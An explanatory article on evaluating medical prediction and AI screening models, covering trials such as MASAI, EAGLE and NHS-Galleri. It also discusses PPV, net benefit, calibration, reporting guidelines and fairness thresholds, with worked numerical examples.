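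For the 31 deaths, transfers to intensive care and sudden moves to palliative care, the difference in AUC between the scores could easily be due to chance. The researchers recommend a GEWS threshold of 8 for calling urgent help because it would raise 0.5 alerts per 100 patient-days, compared with 1.3 for NEWS at its usual threshold of 7. But GEWS would also produce fewer correct alerts, 0.25 per 100 patient-days compared with 0.42. At those rates, NEWS produces about five extra urgent calls for each extra correct one, not three as the paper states. Many hospitals would accept that many extra calls for a warning about a life-threatening event.

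## What randomised trials show about outcomes

The programmes in the previous section counted alerts, referrals and cases. None compared their patients' health with that of a similar group cared for without the model, so they can't show whether the model helped anyone live longer or avoid serious illness.

Threshold B in the earlier example flags 248 people, 50 of whom have the disease. Suppose 80% of those 50 come for follow-up, so doctors diagnose 40 cases. If ten of those cases would never have caused symptoms, treating them can only do harm. If early treatment changes the outcome for one in five of the other 30, six people benefit. The PPV would still be 20% if nobody benefited. Net benefit doesn't show how many people benefit either, because its calculation gives every true positive the benefit the service assumed when it chose its threshold.

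A randomised trial uses chance to assign people, wards or clinics to the model or to usual care. If the groups are large enough, a difference in their later health is probably due to the model.

### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial tested whether software could identify which mammograms need both readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

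The software, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. For the top 1% of mammograms, they were instructed to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. The main threshold therefore determined how many radiologists read a mammogram, and radiologists still decided whom to recall.

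*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the published rates.

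| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| PPV of recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support led to 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers found, with 44% fewer readings. The marginal PPV can't be calculated as 76/83 (92%), because the software also changed which women the radiologists recalled. But false positives rose only from 765 to 772, so finding the extra cancers added little unnecessary follow-up.

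In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that condition. The trial therefore gives good evidence that a programme can avoid almost half of its radiologists' readings without missing many more cancers. It doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers, and it did not compare deaths.

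### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means detecting a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. It raises PPV, because a harmless cancer counts as a true positive. Doctors can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed, but a trial can give some idea of how many there are by comparing diagnoses in the screened and unscreened groups, since two large random groups should develop about the same number of cancers.

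In MASAI, the AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards, a net difference of 65 (420 compared with 355). Some of the 65 may be cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening round or later, which is the aim of early detection, and others may be overdiagnosed. Chance may also explain part of the difference, since a 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from about 10 to 120 extra cancers.

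The uncertainty also affects sensitivity. If none of the 65 would ever have been found otherwise, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to about 77% and remove more than half of its advantage over standard reading.

The types of cancer found provide some reassurance. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. About half of those 23 were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. The other 53 were invasive, but most were small and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes this to suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

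That reading is reasonable but not proven, since a small invasive cancer could be a dangerous one caught early or a slow-growing one that would never have caused harm. The next screening round would be more informative. If both groups had the same kind of screening in that round, and the AI group had about 65 fewer cancers, the extra detections would have been cancers caught early.

### Heart scans and sepsis alerts

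In MASAI, hospital staff followed up the women they recalled as part of an established programme. Such follow-up isn't guaranteed when a model advises busy family doctors. The EAGLE trial tested software that flags patients who may have a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart pumps out too little blood with each beat. The software reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. An ultrasound scan of the heart can confirm the condition, and there are effective drugs for it.

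In *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) randomised 120 US primary care teams, whose 22,641 patients had ECGs as part of routine care. The software that analysed the ECGs flagged 6% of the patients. Only half of the teams could see its results, so the researchers could compare flagged patients whose doctors knew about the flag with those whose doctors didn't.

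| Flagged patients | Doctors saw the result | Doctors did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Had a heart ultrasound | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days | 19.5% | 14.5% |

Half of the flagged patients had no ultrasound even when their doctors saw the result. The true PPV is therefore unknown but probably above 19.5%, because some of the patients who weren't scanned would have had the condition. Showing doctors the results led to 11.5 more scans and 5 more diagnoses per 100 flagged patients, or about 2.3 extra scans for each extra diagnosis. Among all patients, the diagnosis rate rose from 1.6% to 2.1%, while the overall number of scans hardly changed.

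That is a good result from a test patients were having anyway. But the trial's main outcome was a diagnosis within 90 days, which can't show whether the extra patients diagnosed took the drugs, stayed out of hospital or lived longer.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2025) measured deaths in a trial of sepsis alerts covering 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert used qSOFA, which gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state, and it fired when the score reached two. At first, the alert ran on every ward without being shown to staff. Every two months, the researchers made it visible on another five wards, in random order.

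The alert fired for about 15% of patients in the visible periods. Within 12 hours of a visible alert, staff were 30% more likely than after a silent alert to measure lactate, a blood marker of severe illness, and about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%).

Mortality avoids the arguments about PPV in the Epic studies, because a death counts the same way however a hospital defines sepsis. The trial also shows that a crude score can help if staff act on it. However, the estimate depends on separating the alert's effect from changes over time, because more wards had visible alerts towards the end of the trial, which ran through the first part of the COVID-19 pandemic. The estimate also doesn't apply to the Epic Sepsis Model, which flags different patients at different times.

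### A blood test with a high PPV

The Galleri test checks DNA fragments in the blood for patterns that many types of cancer share, and predicts where in the body the cancer is. It leads to few referrals and has a high PPV, but its trial results suggest that these are not enough to help patients.

*Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports on 142,250 people in England aged 50 to 77. They all gave blood up to three times, about a year apart. The laboratory tested samples from half of the participants and stored the other half's. People with a positive result went to the NHS's urgent cancer clinics.

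The trial's main outcome was the number of cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV, when they are usually harder to cure, among 12 types that cause most cancer deaths. The rate ratios in the last two rows were published by GRAIL (2026), the company that makes the test and funded the trial. A ratio below 1 favours the test. The other rows cover all types of cancer.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
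|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 70,325 | 64,498 | 62,323 | 197,146 |
| Positive results | 722 (1.0%) | 518 (0.8%) | 561 (0.9%) | 1,801 (0.9%) |
| PPV | 58% | 50% | 46% | 52% |
| Sensitivity | 37% | 27% | 27% | 31% |
| Rate ratio, stages III and IV (95% CI) | 1.19 (0.98–1.43) | 0.95 (0.77–1.17) | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) | 1.03 (0.92–1.14) |
| Rate ratio, stage IV (95% CI) | 0.91 (0.71–1.18) | 0.78 (0.57–1.06) | 0.74 (0.57–0.95) | 0.86 (0.744–0.998) |

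Grail's multicancer early detection test did not reduce late-stage diagnoses, even though doctors had to investigate only about two people for each cancer found, compared with about 17 for ordinary urgent referrals in England. According to Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test*, the researchers had hoped for a fall of 20%. The confidence interval rules out any fall of more than 8% over the period studied. An editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the main results, gave an "unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test was ready for population-wide screening.

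PPV does not measure how many cancers the test misses or how advanced the detected cancers are, and both affect the stage at diagnosis. Over the three rounds, doctors diagnosed 2,114 cancers within a year of a negative result, and 1,413 of them were at stage I or II, when finding them is most useful. Of the 937 cancers that the test found, only 366 were at stage I or II. Tumours tend to release more DNA as they grow, so a threshold strict enough to keep false positives below 0.5% is likely to miss many of the small ones.

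PPV also fell from round to round. Prevalence stayed between 1.5% and 1.6%, and specificity was about the same each time. PPV fell mainly because sensitivity did, as the first round had already removed many of the cancers that were easiest to detect. A service that planned its clinics around the first round's PPV of 58% would overestimate PPV in later years.

GRAIL argues that the main outcome misses a benefit. Stage IV diagnoses fell by 14%, but a cancer found at stage III instead of stage IV still counts as late-stage. The company also says that the test found stage III cancers whose counterparts in the control group had not yet been diagnosed, and it expects more of those to be diagnosed with longer follow-up.

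The overall counts are consistent with this. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports that screening found 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the control group, a difference of 883. The tested group had 646 fewer cancers found in other ways, so it had 237 more cancers in total. As in MASAI, these extra cancers could be early detections, overdiagnosis or partly chance. Neal and colleagues plan to report on overdiagnosis later.

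The stage IV result is promising, but it was a secondary outcome in a trial that did not meet its primary one, and its confidence interval only just excludes no effect. Fewer stage IV diagnoses may not mean fewer deaths. If the test finds a cancer at stage III a year before it would have reached stage IV, but treatment works no better, the patient knows about the cancer for longer but does not live longer. According to the NHS-Galleri website, the researchers will repeat the stage analysis with another 12 months of data and, in a few years, analyse cancer deaths.

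The trial may also have affected people who weren't in it. *Cancer Diagnostic Delay Rates Associated With a Population-Based Screening Trial* (2026) compared the eight English regions that hosted the trial with the other 13, using about 1.9 million urgent referrals for suspected head and neck, lung or upper digestive cancers. In the first six months, the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for an answer rose from 28.6% to 29.6% in the host regions and fell from 28.9% to 26.3% elsewhere. The adjusted gap was 3.4 percentage points. It grew to 4.8 points in the next six months and was no longer statistically significant after that.

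Positive tests alone are unlikely to explain this. Referrals for these cancers rose by about 24 per 100,000 people in the host regions, or roughly 5,000 extra referrals if those regions have an average share of England's population. The first round produced only 722 positive results across all types of cancer. The trial might have prompted other people to see their doctors, or the host regions might have differed in some other way, since they weren't chosen at random. Still, counting only positive results could miss some of the referrals a screening programme causes.

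### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

A hospital that introduces a model and checks only whether its predictions stay accurate, to avoid the expense of a randomised trial, can miss harm to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with the best chances. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

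Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When everyone has radiotherapy, 70 of the slow-growing group and 50 of the fast-growing group survive for six months, and the model correctly predicts these rates. The hospital then limits radiotherapy to patients whose predicted survival is above 60%. The slow-growing group still has 70 survivors, but the fast-growing group now has only 30. Twenty more people have died, and the AUC has risen because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart.

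A model's AUC can fall because the model helps patients. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. Giving only the high-risk group a drug that halves its risk prevents 20 heart attacks. It also lowers that group's rate to 20%, closer to the low-risk group's 10%, so the AUC falls.

| Use of the model | AUC before | AUC after | Deaths or heart attacks before | Deaths or heart attacks after |
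|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold radiotherapy from patients with low predicted survival | 0.60 | 0.70 | 80 | 100 |
| Give a preventive drug to patients at high risk | 0.70 | 0.60 | 50 | 30 |

A hospital that judged the models by AUC would keep the first and withdraw the second. PPV would also be misleading, because the share of flagged patients who have a heart attack falls from 40% to 20% when the drug works.

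At first, poor calibration gives some warning, because the radiotherapy model still predicts 50% survival for a group in which only 30% now survive. But the usual response is to update the model. The updated model would correctly predict 30% survival under the new policy. It would be well calibrated and have a better AUC than before, even though there had been 20 extra deaths. Doctors who saw the 30% prediction might feel even surer that radiotherapy was pointless for these patients.

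If a model hasn't been updated, good calibration doesn't prove that it helps patients either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setup, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it can't have changed outcomes for any group. Either the patients' treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment didn't affect their outcomes.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues' proofs cover a simple case, with one yes/no characteristic, a single threshold, and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In that case, the direction of the change in AUC shows whether the model did harm, if the mix of patients stays the same. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, and their mix of patients changes, so van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend using the change in AUC as a routine check.

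Most models in the earlier sections are used to refer high-risk people for tests, which is less dangerous than using them to withdraw treatment. But a low score can still appear correct if it leads doctors to look less hard for disease, as may have happened with FIT results in Oxford.

Comparing patients' outcomes before and after a model's introduction is better than tracking its accuracy, but other changes at the same time can distort the result, as may have happened in Manila. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers get access to the model, as EAGLE did.

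### Thresholds that no trial has tested

A trial usually tests one threshold. In MASAI, two radiologists read the highest-scoring tenth of mammograms, but a programme with more radiologists might want two to read the top fifth, and one with fewer might prefer the top twentieth. The trial also used one version of the software and one maker's mammography machines, with 16 radiologists at four sites in southwest Sweden.

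Results elsewhere could differ a lot from MASAI's. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, describes a non-randomised German study in which AI-supported screening recalled 37 women per 1,000 with a PPV of 17.9%, compared with 21 per 1,000 and 30.5% in MASAI's AI group. German radiologists recalled more women even without AI, so the same software threshold might produce a different workload there.

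Running a new trial for each threshold isn't realistic. MASAI began recruiting in April 2021, and its interval cancer results came out only in January 2026. If the true reduction in interval cancers is 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women, eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Two neighbouring thresholds would probably differ by less than that, so a trial comparing them would need even more women.

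Modelling from trial data is the practical alternative, and it works best when researchers also know the control group's scores. In MASAI, Hernström and colleagues did not run the software on the control group's mammograms. Two radiologists read all of those mammograms, so scoring them afterwards would let researchers count the cancers at each score and estimate how many the second reader added. That would help predict the effect of having two radiologists read more or fewer women's mammograms.

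Neal and colleagues similarly suggest testing the NHS-Galleri control group's stored blood later. Some samples would be positive, from people whose doctors had no test result to act on at the time. If many of these people were never diagnosed with cancer, while similar people in the tested group were, overdiagnosis would be a likely reason. If the laboratory kept the underlying scores, researchers could also estimate how many more early cancers a lower threshold would find and how many more false positives it would cause.

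These estimates would still need assumptions about what happens after a patient is flagged. Patients just below the tested threshold may gain less from treatment than those above it, or more if their disease is at an earlier stage. Doctors may also take alerts less seriously when there are twice as many, so the estimates should use the follow-up rates seen in trials like EAGLE and then be repeated with lower rates.

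The results of the NHS-Galleri trial were worse than forecast. Before they came out, *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* used English cancer records to simulate three annual rounds of testing and predicted that late-stage cancers would fall by 6% to 23% over three years. In the trial they rose by 3%. The confidence interval extended to a fall of 8%, so it overlapped only the low end of the forecast.

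## What guidelines ask for and what studies report

Most hospitals will have to choose a model without a trial to guide them. Cabitza and colleagues point out that researchers have tested very few medical machine-learning models prospectively. The main evidence is therefore usually a validation study on old records, which a hospital can use to estimate its own referrals only if the researchers reported the figures needed for the estimate.

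### Three guidance documents

The STRATOS guidance, published as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, lists four things as essential to report: AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the condition.

For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the last of these plots shows that most women with benign tumours had very low predicted risks. The risks of women with cancer were mostly moderate to high, and more spread out. In principle, a reader could use the plot to estimate how many people any threshold would flag, but this is difficult for a rare disease. In the example of 10,000 people, the 198 false positives at threshold B would be barely visible in the tail of the plot.

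*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should include when they publish a study of a prediction model. They should describe who will use the model and where it fits in the patient's care, explain their choice of performance measures, and give results with confidence intervals for key subgroups. Researchers who develop a model should also explain how they identified any threshold. There is no matching item for researchers who test someone else's model, although thresholds often fail to transfer, as with the second Epic model.

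*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging whether a study's results are trustworthy. One of the 18 questions on model evaluation asks whether the researchers assessed performance appropriately, and gives calibration, discrimination and net benefit as examples. None of the 18 mentions thresholds, PPV or workload.

Some of the questions indirectly guard against inflated PPVs. Developers of models for rare diseases sometimes balance their training data so that cases and non-cases are equally common, and PROBAST+AI checks whether they also tested the model on balanced data. Threshold A would have a PPV of 89% on balanced data instead of 7.5%.

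| | STRATOS | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing measures | Reporting a study | Judging a study |
| Threshold | Based on harms and benefits | Explanation required in development studies | No question |
| PPV | Optional extra | Not named | Not named |
| Clinical utility | Essential | Named as an example | Net benefit named as an example |
| Referrals or alerts | Not in the core set | No item | No question |

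A study could therefore follow all three documents without stating how many people the model would flag.

Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models as largely unregulated, and suggest that regulators use PROBAST+AI to assess software submitted as a medical device. Guidance for a single programme can be more concrete. For tuberculosis triage, WHO wants software to reach a specificity of at least 70% while finding 90% of cases. A product that just met this standard would have a PPV of 25% where 10% of patients have tuberculosis, and 3% where 1% do. The UK National Screening Committee advised England to start bowel screening at a threshold that colonoscopy services could manage.

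### Proper measures

STRATOS gives PPV a minor role because it isn't a "proper" measure. A measure is proper if, on average, no model can score better than one that gives everyone their correct risk.

Suppose a service follows up anyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%. Of the 10,000 people it scores, 100 have a true risk of 30%, 400 have a true risk of 12% and 9,500 have a true risk of 1%. The table compares a model that predicts these risks correctly with two that don't.

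| Model | People flagged | Sensitivity | PPV | Net benefit per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct risks | 500 | 45% | 16% | 31 |
| Every risk halved | 100 | 17% | 30% | 22 |
| Every risk raised by 10 percentage points | 10,000 | 100% | 1.7% | −919 |

Only net benefit is highest for the model with the correct risks. PPV is highest for the model that halves every risk, and sensitivity is highest for the one that flags everyone.

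Van Calster and colleagues also distinguish strictly proper measures, on which only the correct risks achieve the best score, from semi-proper ones, on which other risks can match that score but not beat it. The Brier score is strictly proper. AUC is semi-proper because dividing every risk by 100 leaves it unchanged. Net benefit is also semi-proper because it depends only on which side of the threshold each person's risk falls.

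All 11 classification measures in the guidance, including sensitivity, specificity and PPV, are improper at clinically relevant thresholds other than 50% or the prevalence. The published version keeps this judgement. The 2024 preprint warns against using improper measures to assess models, but allows researchers to report PPV with negative predictive value, or sensitivity with specificity, as descriptive measures, provided they also report the core set.

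### Where PPV and net benefit disagree

Researchers who study hospital alerts, such as Romero-Brufau and colleagues, give these figures a bigger role. In their view, an evaluation should pair sensitivity with PPV, the number needed to evaluate or the alert rate at each threshold a ward could use. With the prevalence, the first two are enough to calculate the workload:

People flagged = people scored × prevalence × sensitivity ÷ PPV

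For a rare disease, this pairing is more informative than the pairs in the STRATOS preprint. Negative predictive value is high at almost any threshold, and sensitivity and specificity show how often a flag is correct only if the reader also knows the prevalence.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about whether a change improves a model. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX because it was underestimating risk, then measured its performance again at the 10% threshold. The counts for the recalibrated model come from its published sensitivity and specificity.

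| | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged | 578 | 696 |
| Cancers among them | 414 | 427 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 98% |
| PPV | 72% | 61% |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Of the 118 extra women flagged by the recalibrated model, 13 had cancer, a marginal PPV of 11%. That is just above the threshold, so surgeons who accept a 10% threshold should give these women advanced surgery too. Net benefit correctly favours the recalibrated model, whereas the fall in overall PPV, taken alone, would make it look worse.

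However, the two net benefits are almost identical, even though using the recalibrated model would increase the number of advanced operations by 20%. A hospital with no spare operating time needs to know about this increase, which a decision curve doesn't show.

The objection to PPV is much weaker when researchers compare models at the same sensitivity, as the studies of COLOFIT and the second Epic model did. At equal sensitivity, both versions of ADNEX would flag the same women and have the same PPV, because recalibration didn't change the order in which the model ranked them. A model with the correct risks ranks people in the best possible order, so on average no other model could have a higher PPV at the same sensitivity. The same is true when two models flag the same number of people.

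PPV also changes with prevalence, and Cabitza and colleagues consider it unstable for that reason. They suggest reporting results at clinically relevant thresholds for a range of plausible prevalences, which they say researchers rarely do. PPV's dependence on prevalence is useful to a clinic planning its staffing, because the clinic's workload will change with prevalence too.

Researchers should use net benefit to decide whether a model is worth using, and report the number of people flagged, sensitivity and PPV to show what using it would involve.

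### What published studies contain

Many studies have reported far less than this. An earlier review, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Primary Health Care*, found that 31 of 90 studies gave no performance figures, and 46 of the other 59 used only one measure. The reviewers looked for measures such as sensitivity, precision, F1 and AUC, but their list did not include calibration or net benefit.

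Fairness studies also rarely assess calibration. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) found 184 papers that compared a model's performance between groups, mostly by accuracy or error rates. Only nine assessments considered calibration. A model that systematically underestimates one group's risk will refer too few people from that group, and comparing AUCs might not reveal this.

Decision curves have become common but are still not routine. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023) reports that more than 1,500 papers mentioned them in their abstracts in 2022. A recent review of models for urinary incontinence after childbirth, *Machine learning-based prediction model for postpartum stress urinary incontinence risk*, recommends that future researchers report calibration routinely and add decision curves.

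These counts don't show how many studies justified their thresholds. Cabitza and colleagues say that researchers often use a default of 0.5, which rarely matches a real clinical trade-off. Other researchers derive the threshold from their data. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (2026) reports AUC, PPV and calibration curves, but chooses its threshold with the Youden index, which sets the threshold probability equal to the prevalence. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* explains that data on predictors and disease can't determine the right threshold, because they contain no information about the harm of a false positive or the benefit of a true one. For services that need a single threshold, it recommends a health economic analysis after validation.

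*Explainable machine learning for neoplasms diagnosis via electrocardiograms* reports most of the core set for a model that screens heart recordings for signs of cancer. It gives AUCs for internal and external data, and decision curves that compare the model with referring everyone and referring no one. But it shows calibration only for the internal data. Van Calster and colleagues consider calibration more important in external validation, because a model's predicted risks are more likely to be wrong in a new population.

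### Errors in decision curves

A decision curve can also make a model look useful when it isn't. The most basic mistake that *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* describes is drawing a curve without specifying the decision the model would inform. Doctors could use a model that predicts complications after surgery to select patients for an exercise programme beforehand or to dissuade them from having the operation, and a reasonable threshold for one use would make no sense for the other. The exception is a general prognosis, such as how long a cancer patient is likely to live, because it might inform many different decisions, from retirement to a family visit.

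Many decision curves also cover an implausible range of thresholds. Nobody should demand an 80% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy, so a model's net benefit at that threshold is irrelevant. Researchers should choose a reasonable range before the analysis and plot only that range.

Some researchers work backwards, using the decision curve to choose the threshold. In one example, a cancer model is better than the alternatives only at thresholds between 25% and 50%. Typical biopsy thresholds are around 10%, where using the model would be worse than a biopsy for everyone, so the result doesn't mean doctors should use the model at 25% to 50%. Other researchers ignore such a result and report that the model "showed net benefit over a wide range of threshold probabilities".

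Overfitting is harder for a reader to spot. A model usually performs better on the data used to build it than on new patients. Researchers often correct the AUC for this but not the decision curve, so the curve still reflects the model's performance on the original data.

The other two errors concern how the curve is drawn, and the advice on them needs adapting for rare diseases. The essay suggests starting the vertical axis at about −0.01 to avoid a large empty area below zero. At a prevalence of 1%, net benefit can't exceed 0.01, so half the plot would still be below zero. The essay also suggests calculating net benefit at every 2.5 percentage points of threshold probability to smooth out random variation, though it notes that some statisticians would rather not smooth at all. In the 10,000-person example, that spacing would leave only two points between 1% and 5%, the range in which the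 choice between thresholds A and B changes, so a screening study needs a finer scale.

### One threshold for different groups

A decision curve for the whole population can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the 10,000 people include 5,000 younger people with 20 cases and 5,000 older people with 80. The split below is invented, but it adds up to the totals for threshold A.

| | Younger | Older |
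|---|---|---|
| People | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Prevalence | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Flagged | 200 (4%) | 870 (17%) |
| Cases found | 10 | 70 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 88% |
| PPV | 5% | 8% |

Younger people could object that the model misses half of those with the disease in their group, compared with one in eight in the older group. Older people could object to its false alarms, which affect 16% of healthy older people and only 4% of healthy younger people. If age raises the risk of disease, these differences can arise without any mistake in the model, because a larger share of older people will be above any given level of risk.

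The service could use a separate threshold for each group, chosen to find 80% of its cases. Suppose it then flags 616 younger people, 16 of whom have the disease, and 614 older people, 64 of whom do. Sensitivity and referral rates are now equal across the groups, but PPV is 2.6% for younger people and 10.4% for older people, a wider gap than before. The service also makes 160 more referrals to find the same 80 cases. Neher and Wolfson (2026) note in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* that many definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible, so the choice between them has to depend on what the model is for.

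Net benefit can help with that choice. At a threshold probability of 3%, the original threshold has a positive net benefit for younger people, because their PPV is 5%. With the separate thresholds, which give equal sensitivity, their PPV falls below 3%. By the service's own weighting, following up no younger people would then be better than using the model, so equal sensitivity would harm the group it was supposed to help.

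If a missed case harms younger people more, as in the COLOFIT simulation, it could still be right to give them a lower threshold probability, whether or not that made sensitivity equal.

Researchers rarely assess fairness in this way. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026) reviewed 42 studies and found 63 measures of fairness. Nineteen were designed for health care, and only one, net benefit calculated separately for each subgroup, measured clinical utility. Monnerat's *63 Ways to Measure Clinical AI Fairness* reports that 33 of the 63 depend on a decision threshold, which is often arbitrary.

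In the preprint of that review, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) argue for a minimum acceptable level of performance in every group rather than equality between groups at all costs. They point out that even a perfect model would fail a test of equal referral rates if prevalence differed between the groups. They also warn that net benefit tends to be lower where prevalence is lower. An evaluator should therefore compare the model's net benefit within each group with that of following up everyone or no one, instead of comparing net benefit between groups.

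*Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from an experiment on models that predict death in hospital. AUC, sensitivity and the false positive rate could lead to different judgments of the same attempt to make a model fairer. The paper concludes that nobody can say which method a hospital should prefer without a clinically meaningful threshold or an explicit weight for each kind of error.

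Small subgroups make all of these figures uncertain. With only 20 cases among the younger people, the 95% confidence interval for the 50% sensitivity in that group runs from about 30% to 70%. Studies that also divide people by sex and ethnicity will have even fewer cases in each group.

Subgroup results can also look fair when the outcome is biased. Matos and colleagues describe an American model that used healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the costs reflected unequal access to care. A PPV calculated from costs wouldn't have revealed the problem.

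### A reporting table

The tables below use the 10,000-person example to combine the STRATOS core set with the figures a clinic needs for planning. They assume that the service has 400 follow-up places a year and that clinicians and patients agreed on a range of threshold probabilities before the analysis. The example has no predicted risks, so the first table gives only the observed risk in each score band. A real study would plot observed risks against predicted risks to show calibration.

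Accounting for the capacity rows can change the choice of threshold. At a threshold probability of 3%, A's advantage over B almost disappears when the service has only 400 places, even if staff fill them in order of risk.

| The model and its setting | |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refer for follow-up tests or take no action |
| People scored | 10,000 a year, once each |
| Prevalence | 1% (100 cases) |
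| Follow-up places | 400 a year |
| Reasonable threshold probabilities | 1% to 5% |
| AUC | About 0.87 |
| Scores of people with the disease | 20% below A, 30% between A and B, 50% at B or above |
| Scores of people without the disease | 90% below A, 8% between A and B, 2% at B or above |
| Observed risk in each band | 0.2% below A, 3.6% between A and B, 20% at B or above |

| Results at each threshold | Threshold A | Threshold B |
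|---|---|---|
| People flagged per year | 1,070 | 248 |
| Follow-ups per week | 21 | 5 |
| Share of follow-up places needed | 268% | 62% |
| Sensitivity (95% CI) | 80% (71–87%) | 50% (40–60%) |
| Cases missed | 20 | 50 |
| PPV (95% CI) | 7.5% (6.0–9.2%) | 20% (16–26%) |
| Number needed to evaluate | 13 | 5 |
| Marginal PPV of moving from B to A | 3.6% | |
| PPV if prevalence is 0.5% | 3.9% | 11% |
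| PPV if prevalence is 2% | 14% | 34% |
| Net benefit per 10,000 at 1%, 3% and 5% | 70, 49, 28 | 48, 44, 40 |
| Net benefit at 3% with 400 places, highest risk first | 45 | 44 |
| Younger people: flagged, sensitivity, PPV | 4%, 50%, 5% | 0.5%, 25%, 20% |
| Older people: flagged, sensitivity, PPV | 17%, 88%, 8% | 4.5%, 56%, 20% |
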